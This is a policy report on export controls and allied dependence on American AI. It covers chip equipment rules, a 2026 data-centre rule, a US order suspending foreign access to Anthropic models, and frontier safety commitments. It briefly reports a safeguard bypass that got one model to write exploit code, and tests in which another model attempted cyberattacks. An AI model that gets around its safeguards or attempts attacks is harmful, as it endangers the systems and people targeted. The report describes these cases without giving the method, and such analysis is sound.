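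| December 2020 | The United States adds SMIC to its Entity List of restricted foreign companies and limits its access to equipment for the most advanced chips |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced chipmaking equipment for China as a whole, at first without its allies |
| 2023 | Japan adds 23 items to its control list, and the Netherlands requires licences for more types of machine |
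| Late 2023 | The United States tightens its rules |
| December 2024 | The United States adds 140 companies to the Entity List and applies its rules to more foreign-made products |

The American, Dutch and Japanese rules never matched. The American rules restrict sales of certain types of equipment and sales to named Chinese companies, and limit the help American citizens can give to advanced Chinese chip factories. The Dutch rules, which CSIS has translated in *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, specify machines by their technology or performance. A Dutch or Japanese company could therefore sell an unlisted machine to a Chinese factory that its American competitors could not supply.

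The gap between the rules matters because older machines can still make fairly advanced chips. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML can sell Chinese manufacturers only older versions of its deep ultraviolet machines, which print coarser patterns than extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC has still produced 7-nanometre chips for Huawei by exposing each chip several times.

### How much equipment China bought

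Japan and the Netherlands took months to follow the American rules of October 2022, so Chinese companies had plenty of warning. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Chinese imports of equipment from countries other than the United States had risen by about 70%.

Chinese companies kept buying chipmaking equipment after the new rules took effect. In 2024 they bought $38 billion of it from the five largest suppliers, 66% more than in 2022, according to the Reuters report in ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. The sales were legal and made up 39% of the five suppliers' revenue. A US congressional committee found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that ASML sold most of that year's immersion lithography systems, its best deep ultraviolet machines, to China.

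Some of this equipment was for later use. ASML's chief executive said in July 2024 that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were still struggling to absorb what they had. China's share of the company's revenue fell from 36% in 2024 (TrendForce, 2025) to 27% in 2025 (CSIS, *New Momentum, Old Problems*). Stockpiling would explain this drop, though tighter rules may also have reduced sales. In the bargaining example, the buyer would have used the warning to stock up before the ally stopped selling.

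### Effects on allied companies and Chinese chips

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by economists at the European Commission's research service, measured the effect of the American controls on other countries' trade. It used monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024 and compared controlled products with products and destinations that the controls did not cover.

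American chip exports to China fell by about 21%, roughly what a 4% export tax would have caused. American equipment exports showed no clear change. Equipment exports from the other producers rose by an average of 66%, worth about $11 billion a year, with increases of 139% for the EU and 65% for Japan. The overall increase grew after the first eight months, which suggests that Chinese factories were changing suppliers as well as rushing to stock up.

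Only part of this is a transfer of business from American companies to allied ones. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales in China grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. The companies increasingly shipped from factories abroad, in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Their sales to China were 1.6 times all exports of such equipment from the United States to China in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. Some of the increase in Singapore's exports that Bonnet and colleagues measured was therefore probably in machines made by American companies.

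The controls did not cause a large or lasting fall in China's total chip production. China's share of world output rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, when new factories opened after years of state investment. But these figures count all chips, including the simple ones in cars and washing machines, while the controls targeted advanced ones. Bonnet and colleagues had no production data by chip generation, so they could not tell whether China made fewer advanced chips than it would have without the controls.

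Other evidence suggests that it did. Chinese suppliers provided only 10% to 15% of the equipment that chipmakers in China bought in 2023, almost all of it for older types of chip. Chinese-made lithography machines meet about 1% of the country's needs. Huawei is also expected to produce only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, although chip design and the supply of memory contribute to that gap too.

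The ban on selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China worked best because only one company made them and its government blocked all sales. Partial restrictions on older machines left China time and legal ways to buy them.

China was trying to replace foreign equipment well before the controls, and a government plan from 2015 aimed for a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine by 2030. The threat of controls still affected companies. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from YMTC's production, although no significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time.

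### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and also covers those that supply customers from other countries under a US arms embargo.

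The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several linked sites, or by taking on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The licence requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media.

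The rule places considerable demands on other countries. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States. American officials will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system.

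This fits Farrell and Newman's theory closely. The United States can act alone because American companies design most of the chips and American law still applies to the chips abroad. Officials will also learn from the ownership checks and licence applications who is using the world's large data centres, so the rule has a panopticon effect as well as a chokepoint effect. But enforcement will be harder if other governments do not help, because much of the evidence is in their countries.

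That gives Washington a reason to stay on good terms with them. Yet it announced the rule on 15 November, the same day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology. Washington had just put Singapore, one of its closest partners in that effort, on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Singapore was reviewing the measure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026), while China warned of countermeasures. It is too early to know how much computing power Chinese developers will lose.

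### What allies have won from Washington

The clearest gain for an ally came from the talks on chipmaking equipment. The United States needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation and settled for controls looser than its own. ASML could keep selling older machines in China, where it earned more than $10 billion in 2024. The Dutch had leverage because they could refuse to restrict ASML's sales to China. They did not have to threaten American chip factories, which would have been much riskier.

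South Korea is a weaker example. Samsung and SK Hynix have memory factories in China that need foreign equipment, which the United States used to let them import under a standing permission. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that they now get annual licences instead. The companies' importance to the supply of AI memory may have helped them get the licences, but the new terms are worse because they have to reapply every year.

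An ally's leverage is smaller still when its product contains American technology. For example, ASML makes the light sources for its machines at its factory in San Diego. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls can apply to goods made abroad with American technology. The Elcano Royal Institute describes how this stopped South Korean companies from selling some products to China. Two governments then have authority over the same company, so the ally's government cannot promise a sale that Washington can block.

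Taiwan has perhaps the strongest chokepoint of any American partner but very little freedom to use it. Bonnet and colleagues found that, of the other exporters, only Taiwan's sales of chips and equipment to China fell after the American controls, which they attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry. Taiwan also relies on American weapons and support to deter a Chinese attack, so withholding chips from American customers would endanger the relationship that protects its factories.

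Hosting a hub may not be enough to give an ally control over it. SWIFT is headquartered in Belgium, and European governments objected when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018. SWIFT still suspended several Iranian banks that November, after American officials warned that it could face sanctions itself.

### The dispute over the MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress may soon test whether Europe can do better. American officials had long complained that allied companies were making the sales that American ones had to give up. Van Gerven's *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, threatened unilateral action against this "backfilling". The bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, followed in April 2026. It would extend the controls to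 older generations of equipment, and a House committee approved it by 36 votes to 8. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) notes that American restrictions are also spreading to spare parts and servicing, which Chinese factories need to keep their existing machines running.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, as saying controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Both outlets are Chinese state media and have an interest in transatlantic quarrels,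 but Xinhua was relaying a Politico report.

Sefcovic also said that European controls were effective and there was "no leakage". But the American complaint is about ASML's large sales to China, which were legal. The two sides disagree about what the rules should forbid, so better enforcement would not settle the dispute.

None of the European politicians in these reports threatened to withhold machines from the United States. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the bill may be delayed until next year, but a delay would not prove that the European objections had worked. CSIS had already pointed out that the bill conflicted with the White House's wish to stay on good terms with China.

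A negotiated alternative would take time. CSIS reports that the American export-control agency has lost many experienced negotiators and reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. CSIS also argues that the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose controls beyond those in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses. That claim seems too strong, since both countries adopted national rules in 2023, but further controls could require new legislation.

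### Nexperia and the reach of retaliation

China can also retaliate, and the damage may fall on countries that had no part in the dispute. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that car manufacturers use in large numbers. In September 2025 the United States announced that its restrictions on Entity List companies, which included Wingtech, would also apply to businesses in which they owned at least half. CSIS believes American pressure over this rule is partly why the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia soon afterwards.

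China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of the company's chips. Car makers in several countries ran short of chips, and Honda had to shut down production in Mexico. Neither Japan nor Mexico had taken part in the Dutch decision. The United States later delayed its rule, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025.

China did this without matching ASML's technology, by finding a cheap part that factories could not quickly replace. It could do something similar with rare earths. In April 2026 it combined its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in new regulations on supply-chain security. The EU is exposed because its member states still decide on export controls individually, which lets China pressure them one at a time. Allies that compensate the Dutch for lost machine sales may therefore also have to cover the damage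 from Chinese retaliation, perhaps including losses at companies like Honda.

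## Whether allies can count on American AI

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models, with no exception for allies. The restriction lasted 18 days, but it is the best evidence so far of how the government treats allies when it believes a model is dangerous.

### From the order to the return of access

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations in its Project Glasswing, which use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

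Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

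| Date | US government's action | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Requires a licence for any foreign person | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Exempts some "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | Nobody | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Withdraws the order | Nobody until the next day | US organisations |
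| 1 July | None | The public | US organisations, with talks continuing about foreign partners |

The figure of more than 100 comes from Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The 26 June exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the chosen organisations, so by then a French engineer working for one of them in California could use Mythos 5, even though the French government had no access.

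### The legal authority

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires a company to apply for an export licence, without public consultation. The department had often sent such letters to stop particular sales of chips and equipment to China.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously been used to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

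It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally did not count as one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government has withdrawn it, so a court may never settle the question.

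The government did not publish the letter or explain why it covered allies. Part of the reason may be practical. If anyone with an account could misuse Fable 5, exempting Britain would have required Anthropic to tell British users from everyone else. That difficulty does not explain the list of 26 June, which named organisations one by one and could have included British or Japanese defenders as easily as American ones.

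### How serious was the security problem?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, presented it. Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls.

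Anthropic disagreed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

These are a company's tests of its own product, but the government has not published anything that contradicts them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but he gave no results. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible reason, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but only one source supports it. On the public evidence, the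 Amazon technique alone was a weak reason for shutting out the whole world, though officials may have known more than they disclosed.

### What Anthropic agreed to, and the request to OpenAI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, computing power for testing and a dedicated research team. None of these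 promises gave allied governments a role.

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. In late June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and gave officials the partners' names. The company called this a "short-term step". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

No order forced OpenAI to comply, but Anthropic had received one two weeks earlier. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the resulting system as a voluntary review backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Kessler more or less confirmed this in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's June executive order, which sets up the voluntary review (S&P Global, 2026).

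The OpenAI case also weakens the theory that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Officials were nervous about other companies' models too, though the dispute may have made the order harsher.

### How allied governments reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave the mildest response. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said on 14 June, as quoted in Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). But he thought it would be a mistake to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify".

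The European Commission objected to the unequal treatment. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). At the G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but called their response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday). He warned that France would not buy models from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch" (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026).

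Britain's response is harder to establish. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Downing Street asked for special treatment and that there was "zero chance" of getting it, but the account relies on unnamed sources. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister confirmed only that the government was in touch with Washington. The debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also revealed that Britain's AI Security Institute had been one of a handful of organisations to test both models before their release. British users still lost access to the models along with everyone else.

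Reports also differ on what the EU lost. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the organisations that Anthropic had to cut off. But on 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission is the better source on an EU agency, so ENISA seems to have lost an invitation it had not yet been able to use.

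### A short safety measure or a warning?

There is a good case for treating the episode as a brief safety measure, similar to a car recall over a suspected brake fault, rather than a betrayal of foreign customers. It ended in less than three weeks. American and foreign customers lost Fable 5 for the same length of time, and all of them could still use Opus 4.8. The government relaxed the order in stages as Anthropic answered its concerns, and the technique behind those concerns no longer works well.

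The comparison with a car regulator fails on procedure. A car regulator has published standards, and foreign buyers can find out what the manufacturer must fix, but here the government acted through a secret letter. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. The order could therefore go out without the agreement of the State Department, which manages relations with allies. There is no public sign that Washington consulted any allied government.

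Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this unpredictability is a security problem. Keeping models from foreign safety institutes and allied defenders weakens the evidence and trust that the United States and other governments would need to respond together to a shared crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash.

The exemption of 26 June is more worrying for allies than the original order. On 12 June, officials may have believed they had no time to distinguish allies from rivals. Two weeks later they had a workable list of trusted organisations, all of them American. An ally planning for the next emergency should expect to regain access, but later than American organisations. That delay matters in cyber defence because attackers can exploit it.

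Nor did membership of Pax Silica protect Britain, Japan, South Korea or Australia, despite the declaration's loose promise of access.

### What allies changed afterwards

Some governments acted quickly. France cited the loss of the Anthropic models when it announced it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The Commission said it would "intensify" its talks with Anthropic. G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" in other countries access to the most advanced models. American businesses were also rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, according to Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security firm Corridor.

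Other supposed responses to the June order began before it. The British minister mentioned £1.6 billion for domestic AI companies and hardware, but £1.1 billion of that was for a hardware plan the government had already announced. Canada's investment in Cohere in October fits Carney's advice, but Canada and Germany had launched their technology alliance in February. The order probably strengthened the case for such projects rather than starting them.

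The EU, Germany and the Netherlands kept working with Washington, joining Pax Silica in the last week of June while the order was still in force. They may have wanted American chips and investment regardless, or hoped that closer ties would make another cutoff less likely. Either way, they were trying to protect themselves against another cutoff while still relying on the United States.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. European governments were close American allies but still paid for their own system, Galileo, because no assurance could completely remove the risk. Unlike a navigation system, however, a European frontier model would need replacing every few months to remain useful.

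### What surveys can show about trust

In 2020 CSET surveyed officials from more than a dozen US allies and partners, and 80% said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. The officials were describing their country's view, which may differ from their own. CSET's summary does not give the number of officials surveyed, so the sample could be small.

The Pew Research Center interviewed more than 28,000 adults outside the United States in early 2025. Across 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU and 27% for China.

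The two surveys don't show that trust fell from 80% to 37%, because one covers officials and the other the public, and the countries differ. A person could also think that the United States regulates AI badly but would never cut off an ally, or the reverse. Both surveys predate the June order by more than a year, so neither can measure its effect. Governments' purchases and agreements since then are better evidence, and they suggest that governments trust the United States less than they did but still want its technology.

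### Will the midterm elections make policy more predictable?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Many of them disliked how the administration handled the order. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Some Republicans shared these concerns, and in June a bipartisan group of House members asked whether other companies should expect the same treatment (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*).

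The new majority can call Kessler back and demand documents. It also has some financial leverage, because his bureau wants to increase its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Officials who expect public questioning may write down their criteria before they send another letter.

But the power to send orders like the one in June comes from existing law, and a bill to restrict that power would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Congress may not want to restrict it. Little in the June complaints suggests that members were mainly worried about foreign customers, and the remote-access bill that the House passed in January would give such orders a firmer legal basis. Allies might then have a clearer idea of the rules while still being subject to them.

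### When is a fallback worth its price?

A company or ministry abroad can treat the loss of access like any other insurable risk. Suppose an imaginary company loses a certain amount for each day it cannot use the best American model. For $300,000 a year it can keep a fallback ready, which would prevent 80% of that loss. If each interruption lasts 18 days, like the one in June, the average yearly saving is:

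chance of an interruption in a year × 18 × daily loss × 0.8

| Daily loss | Saving at a 5% yearly chance | Saving at 20% | Saving at 50% | Chance at which the fallback pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $14,400 | $57,600 | $144,000 | Never, with at most one interruption a year |
| $100,000 | $72,000 | $288,000 | $720,000 | About 21% |
| $500,000 | $360,000 | $1,440,000 | $3,600,000 | About 4% |

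A company that would lose $100,000 a day during another interruption should buy the fallback only if it thinks the yearly chance of one is above about 21%. A company that would lose $500,000 a day should buy it even if it thinks an interruption is quite unlikely.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance that the American government will shut foreigners out in a given year. Companies have sold access to large American language models over the internet since about 2020, and the government has used export controls to shut foreigners out once, which suggests a yearly chance of roughly one in six. But Anthropic first gave selected organisations a model with Mythos-level cyber abilities in April 2026, and the export control order came two months later. If such abilities are what alarm officials, the chance could be much higher.

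The daily loss should be the difference between the best model and whatever still works, which in June included Opus 4.8. That difference is close to nothing for drafting letters. It is much larger for finding software vulnerabilities, but a weaker fallback also prevents less of that loss. If the fallback prevented 40% of the loss instead of 80%, the company in the middle row would need a yearly chance of about 42%.

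Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes further work that a buyer may forget. Before switching models, a company has to find every tool that calls the old one, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically. It may also have to repeat its own validation and check its promises to customers. An untested fallback could take most of the 18 days to start working.

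By the same arithmetic, a frontier model is hard for a government to justify purely as insurance. Leicht's joint project would cost about $125 billion a year. If an 18-day interruption had a 20% chance of happening each year and the project prevented 80% of the loss, the interruption would have to cost members about $43 billion a day to justify that spending. The EU's entire economy produces roughly $55 billion to $60 billion a day. The project would therefore have to be justified by much longer interruptions or by benefits other than insurance. A modest fallback is far easier to justify, and it would also help if an AI company failed or raised its prices sharply.

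### Guarantees that would help

A 30-day notice period would have been the easiest way to protect customers in June, because they could have moved to another model in an orderly way. The government would object that a real security flaw would stay open for another month. A compromise would be to suspend unknown users at once and give notice to vetted institutions, such as hospitals, central banks and cyber-defence agencies, whose staff are much less likely to be attackers.

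A standing licence exception would be better still for those institutions, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework offers a precedent. It controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but a licence exception let companies based in the United States and certain allies export them to most countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Such an exception may not last, however, since the next administration rescinded the framework within four months.

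Such an exception for allied institutions would need to cover private letters as well as published rules, or it might not apply to the next letter. It would also need a list of approved users drawn up in advance. AI companies would have to verify those users' identities, which Anthropic could not do on the evening of 12 June.

Agreement on what counts as an emergency would make either guarantee easier to use. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale measures how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. Washington could promise not to cut off allied institutions' access to American AI over a technique that scores below a certain level. Anthropic says the Amazon technique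 would have scored low on the first measure, but allies would presumably want their own testers to confirm such a score.

Companies alone cannot give allies these assurances. A supplier may promise compensation or a substitute model, but it cannot promise to disobey its own government. The United States would have to make the commitment, in firmer terms than its technology deal with Britain, which it suspended after three months.

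Hosting models locally is the only safeguard that doesn't depend on American restraint during a crisis. To host a closed American model, an ally would have to persuade both the company and the US government to let the weights leave the country. Both would worry about theft, and Rozenshtein notes that export control law applies most clearly to weights.

Open-weight models avoid that negotiation, but many of the strongest are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski find them a more capable fallback than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one. Beijing could restrict future releases, and allied governments may not want Chinese models in sensitive systems. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks, so a ministry that hosts it would have to add its own controls.

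## Whether standards agreed by a few countries are kept and spread

Safety standards written by a small group of countries, like a US guarantee of access to American AI, would be worth little if they were not kept. The standards also have to be adopted by developers and governments that had no part in writing them. Some voluntary agreements on AI are now two or three years old, long enough to judge them. Companies have only partly kept their promises, and few governments outside the EU have imposed similar duties by law.

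### How rules spread

A large market can spread its rules because foreign companies want to sell there. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread partly this way. Companies rebuilt their data systems for European customers and then had little reason to maintain weaker systems elsewhere. This may not happen with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by the researcher Christoph that a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the documentation.

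Rules on how developers train and safeguard their models are the most likely to spread to other markets, because making a second version of a model is expensive. Suppose a developer would have to spend $20 million a year to follow a European rule in its other markets. If the rule only requires extra documents, treating European customers separately might cost $2 million, so the developer will do that. If the rule requires a differently trained model, a second version could cost $100 million, so it is cheaper to sell the European version everywhere. Another researcher, Iradukunda, expects the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to become a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself.

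Technical standards can spread without this pressure, because a ministry that adopts one does not have to write its own. A law can speed this up by rewarding their use. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to be obeying the law. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. Developers can use the code of practice as evidence of compliance, but it does not create the same presumption.

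Legislatures can also copy each other's laws, but a copied bill can be hard to pass. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised AI bill closely followed the AI Act, and that universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

Finally, a group can penalise outsiders who ignore its rules. O'Keefe and Amodei propose denying them chips and models, but no group of countries has yet penalised a state for failing to meet an agreed AI safety standard.

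### The Hiroshima Process

The G7's Hiroshima Process relies on publicity. Its code of conduct asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions on matters such as risk management, information sharing and security. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that works on economic policy, launched a questionnaire based on these actions. Organisations describe what they do, and the OECD publishes the answers.

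The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, gives the same number for 4 May 2026, so participation does not seem to have grown. The organizations that reported include AI developers such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also telecommunications companies, consultancies and educational institutions.

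Later in May 2026, the OECD (2026) released a simpler questionnaire, mainly to help small and medium-sized companies take part. Organisations had until 1 September to submit reports for its next review. The change may well bring in more reports, but small companies rarely build frontier models, so the extra reports would not necessarily include more information about the most dangerous systems.

The OECD's analysis of the first reports was favourable, though it relied on what the organisations reported about themselves. According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), it found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many were developing increasingly sophisticated evaluation methods.

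Nobody checks the answers to the questionnaire. Da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) point out in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* that an organisation that completes it can appear under the Hiroshima brand even if its facts are wrong or its safety practices are poor, although the OECD says that a listing is not an endorsement. Da Mota and colleagues propose that governments make reporting compulsory, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding, and that a council of outside experts review the reports. The questionnaire already exists, so making it compulsory would be a fairly small legal step, but reviewers would also need the right to see evidence for the answers.

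### The network of safety institutes

Governments' own testing bodies have worked together more closely. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members are still Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they confirmed a change of name and mandate, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it concentrates on how to test AI well.

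The network has published three joint tests.

| Date | What members tested | What they wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model, on two testing platforms | Whether differences in method change the results, and whether the tools are compatible |
| February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Whether results depend on the language, and how AI graders compare with human ones |
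| July 2025 | AI agents, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | How to test systems that plan and use tools |

These exercises were mainly practice for the testers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' account of the first one focuses on lessons about method rather than the model's performance. Each member recorded exactly how it ran the tests, so members could discuss how their choices affected the results. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the other two exercises. The published participant lists for both name nine of the network's ten members, omitting the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

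The members have since agreed on several principles, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the network's coordinator for 2026, sets out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also test in several languages, because a model's safeguards may work differently in each.

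The network's first best-practice guidance followed in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. This advice is useful groundwork for allies that want to rely on one another's evaluations, but the topics AISI lists do not include what result should stop a company from releasing a model.

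### The promises from Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

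Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published only narrower documents. Most of the leading American developers therefore kept their promise, but 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu are Chinese, so the commitment had the least effect in the country that the allies find hardest to influence by other means.

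The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test just after the deadline and found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the quality of the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. These cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, and draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

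The scores were low, though Stelling and colleagues think this may be natural in such a young field. The more serious problem is that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that promises to stop when a risk becomes "severe" but does not say how it will measure severity can release almost any model without clearly breaking its promise.

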